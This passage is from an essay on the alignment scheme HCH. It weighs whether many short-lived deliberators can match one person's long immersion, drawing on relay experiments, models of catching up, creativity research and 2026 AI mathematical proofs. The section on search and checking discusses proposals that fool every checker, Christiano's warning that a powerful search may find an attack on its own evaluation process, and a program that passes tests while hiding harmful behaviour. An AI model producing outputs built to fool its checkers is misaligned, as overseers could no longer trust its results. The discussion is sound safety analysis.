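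The main comparison was between 53 people who each played four 25-minute sessions on separate days and 53 chains of four people who each played one session. At the start of each later session, the computer showed players the recipe for every item discovered so far, but they still had to make the items again. Another 41 people played for 50 minutes without a break.

All three groups did about equally well in the first 25 minutes. After 50 minutes, the people who had returned on another day were clearly ahead, while the chains and the people who played without a break had similar scores. After 100 minutes, the returning players led the chains by an estimated 285 points (95% interval 147 to 423). In this game, a rested person did better than a newcomer (r > f), and a newcomer did about as well as someone who carried on without a break (f ≈ c).

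Part of the reason was the time spent catching up. In the fourth session, returning players took 3.2 minutes to remake everything they had discovered, while the fourth person in a chain took 8.7 minutes despite having less to remake. In the chains, catching up took about 1.6 minutes longer with each new person. At that rate, the 14th person would spend the whole session catching up. Returning players could also remember failed combinations, which the record of recipes left out.

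A defender of HCH can point out that better hand-overs would remove some of this disadvantage. Deliberators could list their failures. They could also pass on finished results, much as Derex and colleagues suggest giving players the tools themselves instead of the recipes. In HCH, a copy can use a proven lemma without proving it again, so catching up might take much less time. The chains also kept improving from one person to the next, and HCH can use longer ones.

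But those remedies work best for results that somebody can write down and a successor can use without practice. The returning players were faster because they had practiced, and only 25 minutes of practice gave them an advantage over newcomers. This is the most direct experimental support for the third premise, although the game is tiny compared with a scientific problem and every discovery in it fits into a recipe of at most four items.

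## How long each deliberator needs

Everyone in the tool game played for 25 minutes at a time, and newcomers spent more of that time catching up than returning players did. This disadvantage might have mattered less in longer sessions. The fourth premise of the argument from insight is that no deliberator in HCH is immersed for long. How much this limit matters depends on how long an episode lasts and how long a person needs before they can contribute to the problem.

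Episodes are short mainly because researchers need examples from real people to train a machine that imitates the deliberators. At 250 working days a year, 10,000 examples would take about 40 person-years if each took a day, and about 840 if each took a month. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano limited the simulated people to one day for this reason.

### Algebra by evening

Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name a problem that such a system couldn't solve. In 2018 Yudkowsky replied with the calculus example mentioned earlier. The copies in that example know only arithmetic at first, can understand algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. They have to invent a method called Hessian-free optimisation.

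A neural network learns when a program adjusts its parameters to reduce its error, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives that shows how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. Hessian-free optimisation uses this information to choose better adjustments without writing out the table, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. It needs only the product of the Hessian H and a chosen direction v, which a program can estimate from two slopes:

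Hv ≈ [∇E(θ + εv) − ∇E(θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the parameters, E for the error, ∇E for its slope and ε for a small number. The program measures the slope, takes a small step in direction v and measures the slope again.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would make up for not understanding calculus. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any such picture would let someone design a working version of this method, or that anyone who didn't understand calculus would think of it. "Take a small step and measure again" is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why the product Hv is useful or what to do with it next.

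The challenge is harder than the definition of HCH requires, because copies in HCH start with everything the person knows. Copies of a mathematician would understand calculus from the start. Yudkowsky started from arithmetic because, as he understood the plan, a real system would begin by imitating people less clever than average. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. But copies of mathematicians would face the same problem with any concept that takes them longer than an episode to learn.

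He also ruled out in advance a solution in which the copies operate a computer by hand, each changing one symbol according to a rule, and the computer runs an intelligent program. HCH might then produce the right method, but no copy would understand it any better than a dog trained to do the same job. The copies also couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil. This also matters for HCH as a definition, because an answer from a program that nobody in the tree has examined can hardly count as the person's considered judgment.

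Christiano agreed that his scheme can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time. Yudkowsky doubted this, so Christiano suggested settling it by experiment. Inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which their predictions would differ.

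In the comments, Christiano said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like this into tiny pieces without acting as parts of a machine. He expected good demonstrations within one to two years, though those for hard tasks would be incomplete. An ordinary person would answer some of the sub-questions directly, and would work one out in small steps only if a critic challenged the answer.

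Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations existed. Christiano answered that there had been reasonable progress on physics problems easier than Yudkowsky's example, but that it had been much slower than he had hoped. He said the delay had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. The delay is weak evidence against him, since research can be slow even when the task is possible.

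### A week each or ten minutes each

In a more precise disagreement under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter asked how HCH could find out how to copy a human mind onto a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter thought this would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning, with each discovery building on earlier ones. In the commenter's view, HCH could manage that only if its members became "human transistors" who jointly ran an intelligence none of them understood, like ants in a colony.

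Christiano replied that HCH has to divide the problem, not the scientist's year. He asked whether the commenter really thought that 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, couldn't match one scientist who worked for a year. Together they would think for about 1,900 years. They could consider several approaches, and judging each one would involve checking many constraints and building models. Each model would involve several hypotheses, and each hypothesis many observations. Christiano accepted that people can't divide such work with perfect efficiency, but thought they could divide it.

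The commenter agreed, and thought large teams of scientists with a week each might even match any intellectual progress that humans can make, but doubted that much shorter episodes would be enough. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each would think for 190 years in total, but the commenter didn't believe they could match a single scientist with a week unless they acted as transistors.

The commenter's reason was that it takes time to learn what others have found. In a week, a scientist might spend a day or two absorbing the results of decades or centuries of work, and still have several days to extend them. Nobody could absorb that much in ten minutes, so the knowledge would be scattered among people who each understood a fragment. The commenter didn't insist on ten minutes as the boundary, but was more confident that two minutes would be too short.

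Two simple models show when the time per person matters and when only the total does.

### When preparation has to come first

Suppose a problem needs one good idea, and a person who works on it has that idea at a constant rate λ. The chance of having it within t minutes is

p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 1% a minute, a person with ten minutes has a 9.5% chance of succeeding. If 100 copies work separately for ten minutes each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. One person who works for 1,000 minutes has the same chance, so it makes no difference how HCH divides the time.

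Now suppose that everyone needs s minutes to understand the problem and can't have the idea before then:

p(t) = 0 if t ≤ s

p(t) = 1 − e^(−λ(t − s)) if t > s

If s is an hour, copies with ten minutes each have no chance, even if there are a trillion of them. A copy with 70 minutes has a 9.5% chance, so at least one of 100 such copies will almost certainly succeed.

Lengthening an episode brings little benefit once it is much longer than the preparation. With an hour of preparation, a two-hour episode leaves half of the time for finding the idea, an eight-hour day leaves 87.5% and a 40-hour week leaves 97.5%. Copies with a day each therefore need only about 11% more total time than copies with a week each. Critics who argue that HCH's episodes are too short need examples of problems whose preparation takes up the entire episode, because the difference in length between a day and a year isn't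 enough to make their case.

Real problems probably don't have such a sharp threshold, since a few people may have the right idea early by luck. If each ten-minute copy has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, there is a 95% chance that at least one of three million copies succeeds, although somebody still has to pick out the right answer. Adding copies doesn't help only if each copy's chance is practically zero. That is plausible when a copy can't yet understand the question, as when people who know only arithmetic have to improve the training of neural networks.

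The model also assumes that each copy makes an independent attempt. Phil Trammell explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams doing the same work achieve little more than one, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that the research can be divided into different useful tasks. Copies of one person are especially likely to repeat one another's work, so HCH would have to give them different starting points.

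HCH could also try to shorten the preparation. If a first course in calculus takes 150 hours, a student with one eight-hour day would need a course nearly 19 times as fast. Some copies could write textbooks and others could try to learn from them. HCH has an advantage over any real school because it can test every draft on a copy who has never seen an earlier one. Yudkowsky noted that copies who can send text but not illustrations will find it harder to write a textbook that people can read in a day.

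But somebody has to understand a subject before they can write its textbook. The first copies in Yudkowsky's example could write only about algebra. If later copies could learn algebra from that book by noon, they could spend the afternoon on the next topic and add a chapter. How far the series can get depends on how quickly each new copy can learn what earlier copies have written.

### When the notes keep growing

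Let T be the length of an episode and c the time a newcomer needs to absorb the notes. Each person then adds T − c hours of progress, so reaching W hours of progress takes

n = W/(T − c)

people, one after another. Suppose an episode is a 40-hour week and the notes take 16 hours to absorb. Then 2,000 hours of progress, about a year's work for one researcher, takes 84 people. They need 84 weeks instead of 50. That is a modest price, and 84 is far fewer than Christiano's 100,000 scientists.

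However, the notes are likely to get longer as the work continues. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined a scientist who takes a week to understand the work so far and then vanishes without adding anything, as does every scientist after that.

To model this, suppose that absorbing the earlier work takes a fixed fraction a of the hours of progress so far. After n people, the total is

Wₙ = (T/a)(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

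This total approaches T/a but never reaches it. If T is 40 hours and a is 10%, the first person adds 40 hours of progress, the second adds 36 and the third adds 32.4. After 22 people the total is about 361 hours. It stays below 400 however many people are added, so even 100,000 scientists would make far less progress than one researcher makes in a year.

| Time to absorb an hour of progress | Limit with ten-minute episodes | Limit with eight-hour episodes | Limit with 40-hour episodes |
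|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (10%) | 1.7 hours | 80 hours | 400 hours |
| 3 minutes (5%) | 3.3 hours | 160 hours | 800 hours |
| 36 seconds (1%) | 17 hours | 800 hours | 4,000 hours |

If each person has a week, and reading earlier work takes 1% of the time it took to produce, 69 people are enough for a 2,000-hour task. If reading takes 5%, no number of people is enough. So in this model the length of an episode matters a great deal, but adding deliberators makes little difference once there are a few dozen.

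The commenter who wrote about human transistors compared HCH to a short story in which alchemists face this same limit. In the story's example, each person works for 70 years and can learn earlier discoveries in a tenth of the time they took to make, so their knowledge can never exceed 700 years of work. If editors rewrite the notes so that students learn twice as fast, the limit rises to 1,400 years, just as it would if everyone's lifespan doubled. The commenter worried about what would happen if a thinker had 30 minutes instead of 30 years. At the alchemists' reading speed, the limit would then be five hours.

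The limit applies only if each newcomer has to absorb everything, which is rarely true in science. A physicist can make a discovery without mastering all of physics. Results also become much shorter once somebody has understood them. A year of failed attempts may end in a one-page proof, and the next person needs only the proof. The limit therefore applies to each stretch of work between results that people can summarise.

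For some breakthroughs, such a stretch may be long. Suppose Darwin spent 1,000 hours thinking about species during his 15 months of failed theories, and suppose a successor would have needed everything he had learned from them. A relay of copies working one 40-hour week each would then stall before the end unless newcomers could absorb the earlier work in less than 4% of the time it had taken. Nobody knows whether good notes could make this possible, or how much of his experience with the failed theories Darwin needed.

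### Sharing the knowledge between people

Christiano's answer to the case of the alchemists, mentioned earlier, was that people can divide the knowledge among themselves. For example, if a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two conditions, a different person can be responsible for each condition.

If the work divides into m independent parts, each part can have its own relay, and the limit rises to mT/a. If each person has a week and the reading cost is 10%, six relays with a little over 100 people in total could produce the 2,000 hours of progress that one relay could never reach.

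The commenter who had imagined the vanishing scientist doubted that the parts would be independent. A program that plays a board game can explore several lines of play separately, but what it learns from one line may change its view of another. The commenter thought the most interesting scientific problems are like this.

Christiano replied that a copy in one branch can recompute the other branch by asking a sub-question. This is always possible in HCH, but the work can grow enormously. Suppose two branches take 40 steps each, and every step needs the latest results from both. If the copies redo the earlier steps whenever they need them, the last step takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 episodes, or about a trillion. If they can store and reuse earlier answers, about 80 are enough. Christiano wasn't concerned about this much work, because in his plan a trained machine predicts the answers and nobody has to run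 the whole tree.

Repeating the other branch also doesn't help if nobody realises that branch matters. Christiano asked for specific examples of knowledge that many short-lived people couldn't hold between them. Wei Dai gave the clearest candidate in the discussion, a skill that works only inside one person's brain. Without more examples, the objection is plausible but vague.

As a compromise, a designer of something like HCH could give a few deliberators much longer episodes than the rest, so that they could form an overview, as executives do in a company. A third commenter pointed out that companies produce things no employee could produce alone, yet their employees aren't like transistors, because the executives have a good idea of the whole even if they know few of the details. The people who wrote the summaries for Polymath played a similar role. In the earlier example with 10,000 training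 examples, if one in a hundred takes a month and the others take a day, the total is about 48 years of work, compared with 40 if they all take a day and 840 if they all take a month. If only the people who hold the overview need long immersion, providing it may add little to the total work.

### What catching up costs

The tool game gives a rough idea of these quantities. In the fourth session, even returning players spent 13% of their time remaking earlier discoveries, compared with 35% for newcomers at the same stage. If both shares stayed constant, 2,000 hours of new work would take one person about 2,300 hours and a relay about 3,100. HCH could easily provide the extra time, which is about a third more than one person needs.

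But catching up took longer for each new person, as in the model with growing notes. If that time kept growing at the same rate, a chain would stop after only about two and a half hours of new play. This estimate extrapolates from chains of four people, and their catching-up time includes time spent repeating earlier work as well as understanding it.

Ought's relay of programmers supports the commenter's doubts about very short episodes. For the player who spent a whole ten-minute turn reading, c equaled T. Ten minutes of reading would take only 2% of an eight-hour episode, so the failures of Ought's ten-minute relay are weak evidence about deliberators who have a day.

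### Time limits and original ideas

*Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) measures more directly how the time each person gets affects creative work. It combines 57 results from 12 studies that gave some people a short time for a task and others a longer time or no limit. People with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on average, so a typical one did better than 79% of those with less time. This difference is at least twice the average benefit of taking a break in the reviews described earlier.

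The true effect may be smaller. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the studies as weak and none as strong. The ten American studies had an average effect of 0.55, while the other two averaged 2.40. The results also showed signs of publication bias, although these may come from three very large effects in a single study.

Nearly all the studies used divergent tasks, so they don't show whether more time helps people restructure a problem. They also can't separate the effect of time per person from that of total time, because people with longer limits had more of both. A better study for HCH would compare one person given ten minutes with ten people given one minute each.

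The results still suggest why ten short attempts might be worse. More time made ideas more original, by 0.89 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their number or variety. Said-Metwaly and colleagues relate this to a well-known tendency for people to list common ideas first and reach unusual ones only when the common ones run out. In a 2012 study by Beaty and Silvia, people produced ideas fastest in the first few minutes, then slowed sharply as their ideas became more original.

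Getting through the common ideas is a kind of preparation. Suppose a person thinks of eight ordinary uses for a brick before the first original one. If ten copies of that person each stop after eight uses, HCH may get the same eight uses ten times, while one copy who continued would get past them. HCH could avoid some of this repetition by sending each new copy a list of the ordinary uses and asking for something else. But showing people examples can also keep their ideas close to those examples, as Jansson and Smith found with engineers.

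Asking for original ideas may also help. In a second analysis of 165 results from 38 studies, Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that telling people to be creative made their ideas more original by 0.83 standard deviations, almost as much as giving them more time. This estimate may also be too high because of publication bias. The instruction raised originality by 1.84 standard deviations when people had no time limit, but by only 0.49 when they had one, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. A deliberator with a few minutes may therefore benefit least from being told to look for an unusual idea.

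## Replacing insight with search and checking

The last premise of the argument from insight is that nothing else in HCH can replace immersion. Christiano's main candidate is search, in which many copies propose ideas and others check them. Even if one copy among millions has the right idea, someone still has to find out which one.

### Sampling ideas

In the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 post, Christiano accepted that people sometimes solve problems with a stroke of creative insight. He suggested that a brute-force search could simulate this, perhaps using the kinds of ideas people propose. Using such ideas would narrow the search enormously. There are about 10²⁸⁶ ways to fill 200 characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish, but a person who has read the question will usually suggest something relevant.

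*Amplification Discussion Notes*, a summary of an online chat between Christiano and three others, describes some ways to collect proposals. A deliberator could ask a copy for any example that comes to mind, or for an analogy to a known solution that might suggest a new one. Christiano wanted the search to cover everything a person might propose, not only variations on the ten or so proposals already collected. If new proposals take a lot of work to generate, a deliberator could instead study the successful ones and look for a procedure that produces more.

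Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that checkers could cover every possibility, especially when solutions contain continuous quantities, and thought that brute force would be too slow. Christiano answered that HCH can pick proposals at random. He wasn't worried about speed, because nobody would have to run the whole tree. He agreed that the search merely replaces the problem of finding a good solution with that of securely checking whether one is good.

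Search and checking can replace insight only if a copy has some chance of proposing the right idea within one episode, and other copies can recognise it within theirs. An idea with several unusual parts may be very unlikely to occur even to a well-prepared copy. Suppose the idea takes ten steps, each of which occurs to one copy in 1,000. The chance that a single copy thinks of all ten is one in 10³⁰. But if checkers can recognise each step as progress, HCH can build on the best partial idea so far, and needs only about 10,000 proposals on average.

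Search is therefore much more promising if new concepts develop gradually, as Darwin's seems to have done, than if all the parts have to come together at once. The flat warmth ratings on insight puzzles are a bad sign for search, since they suggest that people often can't tell a promising partial idea from a useless one.

### A thousand wrong ideas for each right one

Suppose that a fraction q of the proposals are right. Checkers accept a right proposal with probability d and a wrong one with probability a. For each right idea that passes, the number of wrong ideas that pass is

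a(1 − q)/(dq)

If one proposal in a million is right, and checkers accept every right proposal but also one in a thousand wrong ones, about 1,000 wrong proposals pass for each right one. Collecting more proposals doesn't improve this ratio, because it adds right and wrong ones in the same proportion.

Checking the survivors again helps a lot if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but copies of one person share blind spots. The table shows the effect if one wrong idea in 100,000 convinces every copy who reads it.

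| Rounds of checking | Wrong ideas per right one, independent mistakes | Wrong ideas per right one, some ideas fool every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 |

When checkers share blind spots, rounds of checking after the second achieve almost nothing. They can also eliminate the right idea. If that idea looks strange enough to have only a 50% chance of passing each round, it survives three rounds one time in eight, and the wrong ideas that fool everyone then outnumber it by 80 to one.

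Even an error rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. When Ought had people check claims about film reviews one step at a time, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. If 31% of wrong ideas passed, a single round would let through about 310,000 of them for each right one. A deliberator who can read the whole review should make fewer errors, but the error rate would have to be many times lower.

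### Ideas that fool the checkers

A larger search also makes HCH more likely to find ideas that fool every copy. If one proposal in 100,000 does this, 100 proposals have only a 0.1% chance of including one, but a million will contain about ten. If HCH then picks the idea its checkers rate highest, it may well choose one of these ten, even if nobody intends it. Christiano himself warned that a powerful search might turn up an attack on the process that evaluates solutions. The "virus" he described in his work on considered judgment would be an extreme case.

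Yudkowsky gave an example of a flaw that testing can miss. Someone asks for a program that solves Rubik's cubes and receives one that also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Running the program shows whether it solves cubes, but showing that it does nothing else is much harder.

Christiano replied that the checking can be a far larger operation than the search. HCH could assign a thousand copies to every proposal, so the main question is whether they can safely divide the checking when each sees only a little. He thought this might be possible without circularity. To find out whether a proposal contains harmful reasoning, checkers would need only the kinds of search that the reasoning itself relies on, which should be easier than the search that found the proposal. Each hard check would then depend on easier ones, down to checks that a copy can do alone. This gives reason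 for hope but is not a proof, and he regarded the question as open.

In the chat, he said he saw no way to avoid the problem by collecting safer proposals. People's ideas are less likely to be harmful than arbitrary ones, but they can still be harmful. He wanted the checker to know about any flaw that the proposer knows about. If neither knows, he called the result an honest mistake.

Another participant pointed out that a proposer could start to favour ideas with a hidden flaw before understanding why they score so well. Christiano accepted that this could happen, but considered such mistakes much less dangerous than deliberate deception. That is reasonable if the main goal is a safe AI system. But if HCH is supposed to define a person's considered judgment, an honest mistake is as bad as any other wrong answer, since the person might have noticed it after a few years.

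### How reliable sudden ideas are

Checking would be easier if the copies could say which of their ideas were likely to be right, and the feeling of "aha!" may be one sign. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* describes four experiments by Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), who gave people 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle and asked whether each answer had come suddenly or through deliberate work. The table's figures for the picture puzzles come from Otto, and those for the other puzzles come from *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022).

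| Puzzle | Sudden answers that were right | Worked-out answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a word that goes with three others | 94% | 78% |
| Anagrams | 98% | 92% |
| Picture puzzles made of words | 79% | 63% |
| Scrambled pictures | 78% | 42% |

Part of the gap probably comes from guessing. In the word puzzles, 34% of answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from people who had worked step by step. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) argue in *Insight with stumpers* that comparing the accuracy of insight and step-by-step work is unfair. Someone who waits for an insight and never has one gives no answer, so the failure isn't counted, while someone who works step by step and guesses wrong at the end is counted as making an error.

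Even if the figures are taken at face value, keeping only sudden ideas wouldn't solve the problem of wrong ones. On the puzzles with three words, the odds of being right were about 4.4 times as high for sudden answers as for others. If the same ratio held in HCH, this filter would still leave more than 200 wrong ideas for each right one, instead of 1,000. An "aha!" is also less reliable when correct answers are rare. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports that on one type of word puzzle, only 38% of sudden answers were right, though that was twice the rate for worked-out answers.

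A missing "aha!" doesn't show that an idea is wrong, particularly if somebody else supplied the idea. Strickland and colleagues gave 101 people six matchstick equations and told about half of them that they could turn an X into a V or a V into an X. On the equations that needed this move, people given the hint often found the right answer without an "aha!", and their sudden answers were no more accurate than their other answers. Without the hint, sudden answers were right 76% of the time and other answers 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

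### Insights that are wrong

Theories of insight differ on whether a wrong idea should feel like an insight. *What about False Insights?* explains that the Gestalt psychologists' view of restructuring implies that only a correct solution should bring an "aha!". But Ohlsson allowed for mistaken insights.

Ordinary laboratory puzzles can't easily settle this because people can see at once whether they have solved them. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau therefore used riddles that allow plausible wrong answers. In one, a driver with no headlights easily sees a brown cow lying in the road, although the streetlights are off and there is no moon. The answer is that it is daytime. In a study with 148 people and 25 such riddles, the feeling of insight depended more on how certain people were than on whether they were right.

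Researchers can also produce false insights deliberately. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* primed people with certain words, then showed them anagrams that resembled those words but had other solutions. These anagrams produced the great majority of the false insights. A copy in HCH that has just read its predecessor's notes could similarly have an expected answer in mind. The false insights felt weaker than the true ones, so it might be worth asking copies how strong their insights felt.

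The copy that proposed an idea should not also check it. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* describes people comparing their solutions with the correct ones. They sometimes marked a wrong solution as right, and these solutions had come with stronger feelings of "aha!" than the wrong solutions they marked as wrong (3.29 against 2.44 on average). HCH has an advantage over a person working alone because it can give every idea to a copy that never had the feeling.

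The feeling can also make people more likely to believe claims that have nothing to do with it. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, in *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), showed people factual claims with one scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People who unscrambled the word thought the claim more likely to be true, even when it was false, and the effect was largest when they had an "aha!", at about 0.63 standard deviations. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' concern that advertisers and news media could exploit this. A search that rewards ideas for giving checkers an "aha!" could mislead them in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

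### Worldviews and first impressions

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to claims that nobody can prove, which are closer to philosophy. One was "Free will is a powerful illusion", with "illusion" scrambled. On a scale from 1 to 12, people in the first sample rated such claims 7.21 on average when unscrambling the word gave them an "aha!" and 6.35 when it didn't. A second sample gave nearly the same result.

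Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily. That could explain part of this difference, but not the main result of a further experiment, in which some people solved the anagram alone, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim. Their average rating was 5.98, almost the same as for people who rated each claim before solving an anagram. The average was 6.94 for people who solved the anagram as part of the claim. Either the delay or seeing the word separately was enough to remove the effect. A copy who reads a claim without the puzzle should also avoid the effect.

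An "aha!" about the theory itself may take longer to wear off. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the diaries of writers and physicists, treating the two professions separately. The writers rated the creativity of their "aha!" ideas at 5.07 out of 7 on the day and 4.59 six months later. The physicists' ratings of their "aha!" ideas rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Both groups raised their ratings of ideas that came without an "aha!".

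McGuinness and colleagues think the feeling is less trustworthy when a problem has no single correct answer to test an idea against. The writers' "aha!" ideas also started with the highest ratings, so some of the fall may be a return towards the average. But a second study with 100 people supports the first explanation. When people listed unusual uses for objects, the strength of the "aha!" predicted their own ratings of an idea far better than it predicted the ratings of independent judges.

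### Checking a philosophical theory

HCH is also supposed to give a person's considered judgment on moral and philosophical questions. Some philosophical ideas are easy to check. A copy can test a counterexample like Gettier's in a few minutes, almost as easily as it can check the colouring proof for the checkerboard. A general theory of ethics is harder to check because people disagree about what would count against it.

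In the chat, Christiano described how HCH might search for new concepts as well as new answers. To find something like a mathematician's sense of an elegant proof, copies could propose many concepts and test which best separated successful lines of inquiry from unsuccessful ones. They would also ask what else a person might infer from calling a proof elegant, and whether those inferences were acceptable. Andreas Stuhlmüller, another participant, asked what would happen if the copies didn't yet have the concepts of proof and inquiry. He added that examples were hard to discuss because any example uses concepts people already know well. Copies can at least count the proofs a mathematical concept leads to, but they have no comparable score for concepts in ethics.

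An argument from population ethics, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s, shows what can go wrong when copies check a moral idea in pieces. It starts with a billion people whose lives each have a value of 100. The first change adds another billion people with lives worth 40, which is still good, and affects no one else. The second distributes resources more equally and a little more productively, so that all two billion have lives worth 75. Many people object to neither change. But each round of the two changes doubles the population and lowers the value of each life by a quarter. After 16 rounds there are about 66 trillion people with lives worth 1, which most people think is far worse than the original billion.

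If a different copy judges each round, every copy may approve its own round, and HCH may accept the conclusion. Someone who compared the first population with the last would probably reject it.

A defender of HCH can reply that the argument is well suited to step-by-step checking. Each step takes a minute to understand, and a deliberator can send the comparison of the first and last populations to another copy. The deliberators then know that these judgments can't all be right and can examine them one at a time. On this view, a philosopher who has thought about ethics for 20 years must still be able to give reasons, and other people can check those reasons once they are written down. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts this even for Ramanujan's results.

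HCH could be more thorough than a philosopher. John Rawls described moral reasoning as moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising each in light of the other. A person with 30 such principles and judgments can combine them in about a billion ways, any of which might contain a contradiction. One person could not examine them all, but a tree ten levels deep, in which each deliberator asks ten questions, has enough deliberators to assign a different one to each combination.

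Someone who finds a contradiction still has to decide which belief to give up. That may depend on how well a theory handles many other cases and how rival theories handle the same problem, and people may need to work with a theory for a long time before they can judge this. A book of 200,000 words also takes more than 13 hours to read, so no copy with an eight-hour day can judge the whole book from its own reading.

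There is little evidence that long familiarity makes these judgments more accurate. People who have studied Kant all their lives still disagree about whether he succeeded, and someone who has spent ten years on a theory may be too attached to it to judge it fairly. But HCH is meant to match what the person would conclude after long thought, so it isn't enough for a theory to persuade the person within a day.

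The same difficulty arises in metaethics, which asks what moral statements mean and whether they can be true. In 1936, A. J. Ayer argued that such statements report no facts and only express feelings such as disapproval. One of the main objections is that someone can say "if tormenting the cat is wrong, getting your little brother to do it is wrong" without expressing disapproval of anything. Philosophers began to discuss this objection widely only after Peter Geach set it out in the 1960s.

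Copies who tried Ayer's theory on every common type of sentence might have found this objection in an afternoon. But later philosophers have built more complicated versions of the theory to meet it. To judge whether these succeed, a checker has to understand the logic, the rest of the theory and its competitors together.

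## AI systems as a test of discovery in short episodes

An AI company can run a thousand copies of a model for a day each, which nobody can do with a human philosopher. Like the deliberators in HCH, these copies all start with the same knowledge and habits. In 2026 such models proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, some apparently within hours. These proofs may be evidence against the need for long immersion, depending on how the models worked and what they had learned beforehand.

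### What a model can keep in view

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Training sets the strengths of the connections in the model's network, and in ordinary use these don't change while it works on a problem, so whatever it finds out has to stay in the window or go into a file. When the window fills up, the model can write a summary and continue from that, or another copy of the model can continue from its notes.

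A model's closest equivalent to an episode is therefore one context window. A job that doesn't fit in one window becomes a relay like the one Ought tried with programmers, except that each new copy of the model can read ten pages of notes in seconds.

### Fourteen million tokens

In the logic problem 3-SAT, each of n variables is true or false, and a formula lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver must determine whether any of the 2ⁿ possible assignments meets them all. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the long-standing assumption that the worst cases take exponential time, meaning at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The bibliography includes several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional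 number system with no obvious link to true-or-false puzzles. This suggests that the model connected distant fields, as Poincaré did on the cliff.

According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. In its short statement on the origin of the result, Anthropic doesn't say how long the model ran, how many agents took part or what they passed to one another.

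These omissions leave it unclear whether a relay made the discovery. If the model's context window held a million tokens, as those of some public models do, the work would have filled at least 14 windows. The windows could have run in sequence, with notes passed from each to the next, which would be evidence that a relay can make a discovery. Or separate copies of the model could have tried independently until one succeeded, in which case a single window was enough and no notes were passed on.

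The episode may also have been longer than it looks. Fourteen million tokens are about 10.5 million words, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need nearly 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to say them. A model that finishes within a day may therefore have done as much explicit reasoning as a researcher does in half a year, though the comparison is rough because people do much of their thinking without words.

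### A new code for Unique Games

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must be satisfied at once. For example, if x and y are digits from 0 to 9, a constraint might be that y is three more than x, with counting starting again at 0 after 9. Each value of x then allows exactly one value of y. The conjecture is roughly that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains.

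OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of writing down a choice with enough redundancy that a few random checks can expose a false one. The standard long code records a choice among k options by answering every possible yes-or-no question about it, which takes 2ᵏ entries. A new code is fairly literally a new representation, and the experts had not found this one in years of work. Moshkovitz still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist.

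The proof was one of 372 sets of results that OpenAI released together. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro but gives no separate figure for Unique Games. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate this average very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. They add that OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether the agent had its main idea within one window or carried half-finished work across several.

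Other results came from systems that had spent far less time on a problem than people had. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes seeing a model solve a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The models do not mainly look for clever exceptions, as HCH might do with Gettier's problem. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the results in the October release as counterexamples.

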